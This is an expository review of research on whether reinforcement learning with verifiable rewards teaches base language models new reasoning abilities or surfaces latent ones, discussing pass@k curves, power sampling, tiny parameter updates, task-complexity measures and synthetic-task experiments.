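Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the problem lies in pass@k itself. Their replacement, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. There were too many chains to read by hand, so they used a distilled model with 8 billion parameters as a judge and manually checked some of its verdicts on very hard problems. The judge graded each chain several times, and they reported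 results under a lenient rule (one favourable verdict is enough), a strict rule (all must be favourable) and a majority rule.

They applied this measure to Qwen2.5-32B and the version of it trained with DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the base model reached correct reasoning within a few attempts and the trained model had little advantage. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suspect a mismatch between Minerva and DAPO's training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

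The two groups' checks conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues removed the guessable AIME problems, then read solutions to only a handful of the rest. Wen and colleagues graded solutions to the full exams from a different pair of models. The result from Wen and colleagues is a good reason to doubt that base models can solve a wider range of hard problems than trained ones, but it is weaker evidence that training created the reasoning, because a base model that trails at 1,024 attempts might catch up at 10,000. The judge also checked each chain of reasoning for completeness as well as accuracy, so a model could score higher partly by writing out steps that it used to skip.

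Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning. Let α be the probability that a correct chain ends in the right answer, β the same probability for a flawed chain, and p the share of chains that are correct. The average reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. GRPO subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ. The result averages (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for a correct chain and −p(α − β)/σ for a flawed one. If α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and p is 0.2, the average reward is 0.26. Before the division by σ, correct chains average 0.64 above it and flawed chains 0.16 below. As long as α is larger than β, training makes correct chains more common, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

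The proof is consistent with both sides of the debate. It assumes that the model already writes some correct chains and shows that they become more frequent, which is what Yue and colleagues say RLVR does. Wen and colleagues also saw a limit to this process in their own training run. After about 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its chains still contained flaws. Once every answer to a question is correct, a reward based only on answers is the same for sound and flawed reasoning.

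### Lost diversity

A trained model can score below its base model at large k without losing any skill. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 2% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90%, but the model now begins nearly every attempt with the approach that suits the first problem, and its success rate on the second falls to 0.1%. Its pass@1 is now 45% and its pass@256 is 61%. The model may still be able to carry out the approach the second problem needs as well as before, but it tries that approach too rarely to solve the problem reliably in 256 attempts.

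Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy, meaning less spread in the token probabilities, explains the trained model's narrower range of solutions. They raised its temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. With many attempts per problem (large k), the trained model's results improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, and they concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing. However, a higher temperature makes every token choice more random, so it also makes careless choices more likely, and it can't selectively restore an approach that training has suppressed.

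Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, examined where in an attempt a model loses solutions. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers knew which ones a model had stopped producing. They grouped solutions by "entrance", the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The probability of solving a problem through an entrance is the probability of choosing it multiplied by the probability of finishing correctly from there, and training could reduce either one.

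In one of their two experiments, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters using PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and made 320 attempts at each of 150 problems. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5% to 28.5%, while pass@256 fell from 60% to 38.5%. The average share of a problem's valid solutions that the model found at least once fell from 34% to 11%. Even with 2,048 attempts per problem, the final model failed to solve 33 problems that it had solved at step 50.

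Zhou and Li then gave the final model a short opening it had not chosen, such as "Let me try: 4 *". The share of attempts that completed a solution of that type rose from 1.8% to 21.2%, compared with 11.3% for the step-50 model given the same kind of help. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but much less likely to begin them. They also found 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given those openings, the final model completed 53% of its attempts, about as many as before.

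In Countdown, then, most of the narrowing was a loss of access, as the diversity objection predicts. Asking the model for a different method barely widened the range of its solutions, but mixing some of its later layers with their values from step 50 widened it by 37% with no loss of accuracy.

These comparisons start at step 50 because fewer than 3% of the untrained base model's answers followed the required format, and its pass@256 was only 23%. By the end of training, pass@256 had risen to 38.5%. The range of problems the model could solve first widened, probably in large part because it learned the format, and then narrowed. A study that compared only the base and final models would have reported a gain at large k and missed the narrowing.

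The same tendency to settle on one opening appears in ordinary mathematics. Zhou and Li examined two of the SimpleRL models on six benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training raised pass@1 from 38% to 51% and left pass@64 at about 76%, while the variety of first calculations fell by 30%. In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find how many cookies a man baked last year. Ten of the base model's 59 correct answers worked backwards from the final number of cookies, but none of the trained model's 64 answers did.

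RLVR does not always have this effect. OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, learned from written solutions and then from comparisons between answers before RLVR. Over those stages its pass@1 rose from 45% to 61% and its pass@64 from 78% to 83%, and its first calculations stayed about as varied as before. How much a model narrows seems to depend on the training before RLVR as well as on RLVR itself.

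A trained model's lower curve at large k is therefore poor evidence that it has lost an ability. The main evidence for the view that RLVR releases existing abilities is the base model's own curve, which shows that it solves many of these problems within a few hundred attempts. The diversity objection does not affect that evidence. It does weaken the evidence from lists of solved problems, because a trained model might also have gained abilities that it rarely starts to use.

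### Larger models, longer tasks and better prompts

The models in these experiments are small and their training was short. In the GRPO run in the table, Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem, or about 460,000 in total, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Developers now train much larger models for much longer. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time, and a training method that keeps improving performance over long runs of reinforcement learning. Rising scores fit both views, so only comparing pass@k before and after training would show whether the crossing persists at that size.

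Some evidence suggests that the base model already contains the solutions that reinforcement learning finds. In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues presented a preliminary experiment on Magistral Medium, which they described as close to the frontier in reasoning and trained purely by RLVR, and said that their conclusion held there too. They are more cautious on their website, where they deny claiming that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base. They say that larger models and more training data could change the result, and that they were working on a comparison of DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero.

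Claims of new abilities also depend on how many attempts the starting model was given. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported four AIME problems that the trained model solved and its starting model, a distilled version of Qwen, did not solve in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model more and found solutions to three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and to the fourth after 5,120. They published chains of thought for all four, which matters because random guessing would almost certainly produce a correct AIME answer in 5,120 tries.

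Another approach is to test models on problems that base models can't solve. *MATH-Beyond* is a benchmark of high-school mathematics problems, chosen because common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve them even with heavy sampling. Two models trained with reinforcement learning also did poorly on it with 1,024 attempts per problem. We would expect this if training mostly brings out existing abilities, but both models have only 1.5 billion parameters, so it would have been surprising in any case if they had solved problems that much larger models can't. One of the two came from the ProRL project, whose developers nevertheless report that longer training enabled it to solve problems that its own starting model couldn't.

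Task length also matters, because a base model catches up within a few hundred attempts only if it has a reasonable chance of getting every step right in one of them. The model in the 20-step example, which gets each step right half the time, would have about a 0.1% chance of finishing the task in 1,024 attempts. Competition problems have short solutions, so a crossing on them is no reason to expect one on work that takes hundreds of dependent steps.

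Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of the base models' prompts because the examples might have taught the models how to reason. They note that without them the base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Their curves therefore show whether sampling could find solutions under the trained model's own prompt, but not whether a better prompt would have made the base models produce those solutions reliably. Some of the trained models' lead at k = 1 may come simply from answering in the expected format, which a few worked examples can often teach a base model without any training.

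## How little does it take to make a base model reason?

The base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed hundreds of attempts at a hard problem, and a checker to pick out the successes. If an ability is promptable or easily trainable, a small intervention should make it appear in a single attempt. Researchers have tried interventions of very different sizes, from a new way of sampling answers to training only 13 parameters. They often report the share of the RLVR gain that an intervention recovers, meaning its improvement over the base model divided by that of full RLVR. If RLVR raises a score from 10% to 20% and a new prompt raises it to 15%, the prompt recovers half of the gain.

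### Drawing likelier answers

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only how they sampled answers from a base model, not its parameters. If the model gives an answer probability p, their method aims to sample that answer with probability proportional to p^α, with α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) explain in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* that this "power sampling" rests on the premise that a base model's more probable answers to a question tend to be the correct ones. If RLVR only concentrates the model on those answers, sampling should be able to do the same.

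Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40% and only one continuation. The second has a probability of 60% but splits evenly between two continuations, so each full solution has a probability of 30%. At a temperature of 1/4, the second opening is sampled 84% of the time, since its share is 0.6^4 / (0.4^4 + 0.6^4). Power sampling produces the first opening 61% of the time, since its share is 0.4^4 / (0.4^4 + 0.3^4 + 0.3^4), which favours the opening that leads to the most probable full solution.

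Exact power sampling would require adding up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it. The algorithm computes the ratio of the new version's p^4 to the old version's, corrected for how likely the model is to propose each version. If the ratio is at least 1, the new version replaces the old one. Otherwise, the new version replaces it with a probability equal to the ratio. After ten rewrites, the model adds the next block.

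The method uses no answer key and no training, but it discards a lot of the text it generates. It generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewrites per block, T is the number of tokens in the answer and B is the number of tokens in a block. The multiplier is 8.84 for answers averaging 679 tokens and grows with length, so an answer of 6,500 tokens would require generating about 85 times as many tokens as usual. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster with a different algorithm for the same target.

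In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's method on newer models and harder problems. The table shows both groups' scores with one final answer per attempt. MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, is generally much easier than the AIME.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After RLVR | Gain recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
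| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 87% | Karan and Du |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% | 86% | Karan and Du |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% | 18% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% | 19% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% | 27% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% | None | Zhang and colleagues |
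| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% | 31% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% | None | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% | None | Zhang and colleagues |

The results on MATH500 differ widely partly because the baselines differ. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 95%, while Karan and Du report low-temperature sampling separately from their baseline. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a low temperature alone raised the score from 49.6% to 69.0%, two thirds of the RLVR gain, without extra compute. Power sampling recovers 61% of the remaining gain. That is still well above 18%, so the choice of models and the strength of the RLVR training probably matter too.

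Power sampling brought no consistent benefit on the AIME. Its one success, with the smaller model on the 2025 exam, was hardly better than greedy decoding, which scored 13.3%. Zhang and colleagues also found that the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text may produce more of it. The test is not quite fair to the idea, though, because the model still made only ten rewrites per block when the blocks were 512 tokens long instead of 192, to allow answers of up to 8,192 tokens in 16 blocks. The algorithm may have stayed far from the distribution it was meant to approximate.

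Power sampling did better outside mathematics. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 32.9% to 57.3%, while the RLVR version, trained only on mathematics, scored 53.7%. Karan and Du report a lead of almost 60 points over RLVR for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. But RLVR had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the lead mostly reflects a training run that failed on programming.

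### The tokens that matter

Most tokens in a solution are nearly determined by the text before them. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that power sampling departs from ordinary sampling mainly at a few points where the base model is unsure how to continue. RLVR also changes few token choices, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether those changes account for its gain.

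In one experiment, Qwen3-4B and its RLVR-trained version ran side by side on the same text. When their most probable next tokens differed, the trained model's choice was used. Otherwise, the next token was sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, this raised the base model's score from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. The mixture recovered 90.5% of the gain from RLVR, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%.

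Every mixed response began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and continue by itself, it scored 13.2%, so that one token accounted for 35% of the gain. The exact share is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% and the untouched base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

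The later choices contributed more, and they were hard to imitate. Using the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement gave 14.7%, so the trained model's choices helped beyond making the text less random. Rules that inserted "Wait", a word the trained model uses often, cut the score to 4.5%. In successful mixed responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the changes were to ordinary content words. The base model's uncertainty predicted well where RLVR had changed the probabilities most, but not which token to choose there.

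The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model chose roughly 250 tokens in each, or 4%. In the 20-step example, correcting one token per step could raise the chance of success from one in a million to nearly certain. A few tokens can therefore supply nearly everything the base model lacked. Still, the experiment shows that the base model can write the other 96% of a good solution when something else makes the difficult choices.

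The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be chance. This fits the finding that RLVR can make a model stop using useful openings that it could still finish.

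### Steering the base model

Another approach, called steering, changes a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes text. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering to build hybrids of base models and reasoning models.

The researchers first grouped the sentences in reasoning models' chains of thought by the behaviour they express. One such behaviour might be backtracking after a mistake. They found these groups with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into a limited number of features. For each behaviour, they looked for a vector (a list of numbers) that makes the base model show that behaviour when added to its activations. A classifier based on the reasoning model determined when to add each vector, and the base model wrote the text.

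In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Venhoff and colleagues compare nine pairs of base and reasoning models. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models in the four pairs trained with reinforcement learning, and 11% in the four trained by distillation. The ninth had received both kinds of training. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. Yue and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve and RLVR did not.

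The 76% is good evidence that the base models could carry out the individual behaviours, but weaker evidence that they could reason, because a reasoning model determined when the hybrids used each behaviour. Deciding when to check a result may be a large part of reasoning, as the failure of the rules for inserting "Wait" suggests. The 11% shows that this set of vectors and timings reproduces little of the improvement from distillation. It doesn't measure how much new ability distillation adds, because the figure could also be low if distillation changed existing mechanisms in ways that a few vectors cannot express.

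### One problem, thirteen parameters

The next interventions change the model itself. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR on a single problem could match RLVR on thousands. The model's test scores kept rising after it had mastered the training problem, and they rose in other subject areas too. The researchers infer that the base model already had the reasoning ability.

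One problem can show a model which of several ways of responding it already knows earns a reward, though it can't teach the mathematics needed for hundreds of other problems. In an example from Donoway and colleagues, a model might respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example with the answer "4" largely settles which kind of response is wanted. If a model begins with 1,000 equally plausible rules for responding and an example fits only one, the example removes about 10 bits of uncertainty. The correct answer may matter even less than this suggests, since researchers have raised some Qwen models' scores with random rewards.

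Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used thousands of training problems but drastically limited what training could change. A model's layers consist mostly of large matrices of numbers. A common method called LoRA freezes each matrix W and trains a small correction to it, but even its smallest setting has about 3 million trainable parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the correction

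W′ = W + UΣ(v_1P_1 + … + v_uP_u)V^T.

U, Σ and V come from a standard factorisation of W and represent its strongest directions. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v_1 to v_u, and different layers can share them. Thirteen such numbers at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes.

Training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 76% to 91%, about three quarters of the gain expected from full training. A table elsewhere in the same paper lists 88.2% before training and 91.8% after, a gain of less than 4 points. The 88.2% baseline comes from another project, and differences in prompts or answer formats could explain the discrepancy. On either figure, the model could already solve most of the problems before this training. It had also been instruction-tuned, so it was not a base model.

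The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the base models in Karan and Du's experiments, give a better idea of how far small updates go.

| Test | Untrained | 196 parameters | 100,352 parameters | All 7.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.5% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 90.2% |
| MATH500 | 63.6% | 62.0% | 78.6% | 80.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Average of six tests | 37.2% | 43.7% | 55.0% | 59.5% |

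With an update of 196 parameters, the model recovered 29% of the average gain. With about 100,000, still tiny compared with the model's 7.6 billion, it recovered 87% of the gain on GSM8K and 90% on MATH500, but only 63% on the AIME. The AIME has just 30 problems, so that shortfall amounts to about three problems.

Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, even in absolute terms. Morris and colleagues suggest that very large models may need only a handful for many tasks. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar size, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

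### Why imitation needs a larger update

Morris and colleagues also trained the same model by supervised learning, in which it learns to reproduce written solutions. With 13 trained parameters, it scored 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. With 120, it scored 84%, compared with 95%. Supervised learning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance as reinforcement learning.

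Their explanation is that each method trains the model to learn something different. Supervised learning trains it to predict every token of the written solution. A solution might introduce a variable called x, write "therefore" instead of "so", and do the division before the addition. Perhaps only one of these choices affects whether the answer is right, but the training loss includes them all, so a small update has to divide its capacity between useful reasoning and the writer's habits.

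In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, so it doesn't have to learn anyone else's style. The only outside information is the reward, which for a right-or-wrong answer is at most one bit per attempt. If successful attempts contain "therefore" about as often as failed ones, the word's effects on the update tend to cancel out over many attempts. Training consistently reinforces habits that make success more likely, such as working through more steps. The update can be small because it needs to store little besides these habits.

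Whether a tiny update works may depend on who writes the training text, rather than on whether the training signal is a reward. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a teacher model with RLVR, then used it to train a student with TinyLoRA. The student wrote its own attempts, and the teacher provided a signal for every token. The students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, this method also earned rewards about 10% higher than applying RLVR directly to the small update. A tiny update can therefore work with a detailed signal at every token, as long as the model writes its own text.

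### Measuring the change in bits

Prompts, training examples and parameters are hard to compare directly. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale by treating every intervention as a computer program. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the score. With access to a model's parameters θ, it becomes

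C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of trained parameters. Its length includes this material and the code that applies it, but not the model or standard software libraries. If reaching a given score takes a very long program without the model and a short one with it, the model contains most of the information needed for the task.

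No general method can find the shortest program, so every measured length is an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many prompts, data subsets and parameter updates and kept the best results at each length. For Olmo3-32B, an open pretrained model, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, roughly the size of a short paragraph) was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. How latent the ability appears depends heavily on the target score, since reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, around 275 times as many. Much larger programs brought no substantial improvement.

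They also compared models before and after post-training. The best GSM8K score they could get from the pretrained Olmo3-7B was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best score before post-training was 58.4%, with a program of 50 billion bits, about the size of the model itself at 16 bits per parameter. After post-training, its best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than 10,000 bits again helped little.

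Post-training therefore made high scores much easier to obtain, but these results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which was only one stage of Olmo3's post-training. The post-training also included the GSM8K training problems, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say could explain part of the effect. It also did more than make reachable scores easier to obtain, since it raised SmolLM3 from 58.4% to 82.8%, a score that none of the programs they tried had reached before post-training.

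Excess description length measures what a model absorbs while it trains. For each training example, one records how many bits the model needs to encode the correct answer before learning from it. One then subtracts the number of bits that the fully trained model needs for an average new example, and adds up the differences:

EDL = Σ (ℓ_i − L_test).

Here ℓ_i is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th answer, and L_test is the average number of bits the trained model needs per answer on new examples. Suppose five successive answers take 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits, and the trained model needs 1 bit for each new one. The total is 9 bits, and the trained model would need 5 bits for five new answers, so the excess is 4 bits. If the answers are random, training can't improve predictions of new ones, so the expected excess is zero.

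Donoway and colleagues expect learning curves to differ depending on whether training brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one. When a few examples identify a rule the model already has, the loss per answer falls quickly and later examples add little. When a task requires many separate pieces of knowledge, the benefit of another example can grow until the model has seen nearly all the pieces. If each example shows one of 50 equally common pieces at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. Learning an answer format also makes the loss fall quickly at first, so it can be mistaken for a latent ability unless researchers score only the answers.

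These predictions come from toy models, and Donoway and colleagues leave measurements of real models to a companion paper. They also define the quantity for training on given answers, so the formula doesn't apply directly to RLVR.

### From a small change to an existing ability

Twenty-six bytes are far too few to hold a general method for understanding and solving word problems. If they turn failure into success on GSM8K, nearly all of the required ability must already have been in the model. The bytes would then act like a command of a few letters that starts a program with millions of lines of code. Morris and colleagues similarly theorize that the knowledge is already there and training changes only the style, perhaps by making the model write longer answers.

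The inference is weaker when a short program uses a lot of computation. For example, a short program could list every possible formal proof, from the shortest upwards, and check each with a proof assistant. Given unlimited time, it would prove every provable theorem without a language model. Task complexity measures only the program's length, so proving theorems would count as a simple task even though this program would be useless in practice. The objection applies to power sampling, which achieves its gains by generating many times more text, but largely not to TinyLoRA, because the adapted model uses roughly the usual amount of computation per token.

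Finding a small update can also take a lot of computation. Morris and colleagues' GSM8K run made about 90,000 attempts to set 13 numbers, with four attempts at each of about 7,500 problems in each of three passes. Zhu and colleagues first trained a much less restricted teacher and then compressed what it had learned. The size of the final update shows how little had to change, but it doesn't measure the searching and checking needed to find that change. Harding and Sharadin's test of whether an ability was already present also takes computing power into account, so under that test a tiny update found by a huge search would be weaker evidence than its size suggests.

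These methods also recover a smaller share of the gain on harder problems. Power sampling recovered about a fifth of the gain on MATH500 for the Qwen3 models and had no consistent effect on the AIME. Updating 100,000 parameters recovered a smaller share on the AIME than on the easier tests. Better methods might close these gaps, since the failure of one intervention doesn't show that others would fail. For now, the evidence for an existing ability is strongest on problems that the models could often solve already.

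Research differs more from these tests than the AIME does from GSM8K. Morris and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend beyond mathematics, to science or creative writing. Finding their 13 numbers also required an answer key. Power sampling does not, but it assumes that probable answers are good, and the model may assign a new idea a low probability. If a routine but wrong approach has a probability of 10% and the correct new one has 1%, power sampling with α = 4 raises the odds in favor of the wrong approach from 10:1 to 10,000:1.

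## Can reinforcement learning add abilities that the base model lacked?

Better sampling and tiny updates recover most of RLVR's gain on problems a base model can often already solve. A new ability would have to show up on problems the base model almost never solves. RLVR has difficulty with these because it learns only from the model's own attempts.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, converts rewards into a weight for each attempt, known as its advantage. Suppose the model makes G attempts at a problem and m of them succeed, and each success earns 1 and each failure 0. The average reward is m/G, and the standard deviation is √(m(G − m))/G. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives

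advantage of a success = √((G − m)/m)

advantage of a failure = −√(m/(G − m)).

Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. A rare success has a strong effect because its advantage is large. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure has −0.26. If eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has −1.

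If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards for that problem do not change the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a group contains the necessary mix of successes and failures. If each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. For groups of 16, that is about 15% when p is 1%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%.

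Very hard problems can still be useful for training. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could have a success rate as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level, and at that rate about one in six groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. Training runs also return to the same problems, so even at a success rate of 0.1%, 30 passes with 16 attempts each have a 38% chance of producing at least one success.

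A theoretical result by Foster and colleagues (2025) generalises the difficulty. As Yuan and Xie (2026) explain in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, the number of samples that reinforcement learning needs to get close to the best possible model is at least proportional to

min{C, exp(R/β)}.

C is the largest ratio between the probability that the best model gives an answer and the probability that the base model gives it. R is the maximum reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. If the best model nearly always gives an answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts, C is about a million. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the other term is about 485 million. The bound depends on the smaller term, so it is on the order of a million samples. This is the worst case, and a problem that shares its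 steps with easier problems may need far fewer.

### Practising the steps separately

The model uses the same network for every problem, so training on one problem can change its success rate on another where it has never earned a reward. Developers can start with easier problems, such as shorter versions of the 20-step task, and move to harder ones as the model improves. They can also train the steps of a hard problem one at a time, until the model is good enough at each to complete the whole problem.

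For *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) invented four algebraic systems that models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining. One imitates a machine with three letter wheels. Each wheel counts up from A = 0 and starts again after Z, so adding A,C,Z to B,B,C gives B,D,B. The researchers used GRPO to train six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

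Wang and colleagues gave each starting model 128 attempts per problem. Of the problems that it failed every time, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and those problems averaged about 60%. They explain this with the same arithmetic as in the 20-step task. If training raises the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, success on the whole chain rises from 0.24% to 17%. Across their models, the product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on the whole expression well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

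Wang and colleagues count an ability as absent if exhaustive sampling fails to produce a solution, but 128 attempts are far from exhaustive. In their own example, a model with a 0.24% success rate would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, but it would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts 92% of the time. The solution was therefore findable by the usual pass@k standard. Part of the gain may have come from learning the answer format, since the reward on single operations started near zero and rose sharply within 100 training steps.

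The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had handled well before, while the Qwen models lost little.

### A language with known rules

Nobody can search all of an ordinary model's pretraining data for traces of an ability. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by generating all the data themselves.

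Their artificial language has 20 letters, and each letter has one to three fixed strings of two to six letters that it can expand into. A contraction reverses an expansion, so if b can expand into dff, dff can contract into b. No two letters share a string, so every contraction has one correct result. The researchers trained a 12-layer network from scratch on chains of random expansions and contractions, with one rule applied at each step.

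They then used GRPO to train the network to contract a long string back to the single letter it grew from. An answer earns 1 if it follows the format and ends in the right letter, and 0 otherwise, whether or not the steps in between obey the rules. Answers can be at most 256 tokens long. The shortest solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but is one step too long at difficulty 2 and four steps too long at difficulty 5. The training problems covered only difficulties 1 to 3.

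The table shows how many of the 16 test problems at each level the network solved before reinforcement learning.

| Difficulty | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After reinforcement learning, the network solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The base network had failed all 32,768 attempts across these two levels, so its average success rate there was probably below 1 in 10,000. Yue and colleagues guessed that reinforcement learning might still find a solution at around that rate.

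The network got under the limit by developing shortcuts that combine more than one rule in a single step. If ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, it can replace bae with a in one step, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. In a parallel contraction, it applies two unrelated rules at once, for instance by replacing dffae with bc. The researchers knew every rule, so they could use a program to check whether each shortcut was valid.

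The shortcuts appeared late in training. For about the first 5,000 iterations, the network mainly got better at ordinary contractions. Macro contractions then began to spread and outnumbered ordinary ones by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions came later still. The discovery of new macro rules peaked around iteration 10,000, and by the end most of the macro contractions the network used were ones it had found earlier. Someone who stopped the run at iteration 4,000 would have concluded that reinforcement learning only strengthens abilities the network already has.

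This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something absent from the pretraining data, in this case a faster way of doing a task whose individual steps the network already knew. The length limit explains some of the base network's failures, since a longer limit would have allowed solutions that apply one rule at a time. It doesn't explain all of them, because the network solved only 10 of the 16 problems whose solutions did fit.

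### Why failed attempts were useful

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. Performance improved faster at first than with GRPO but soon levelled off, while with GRPO it continued to improve, especially on the hardest problems.

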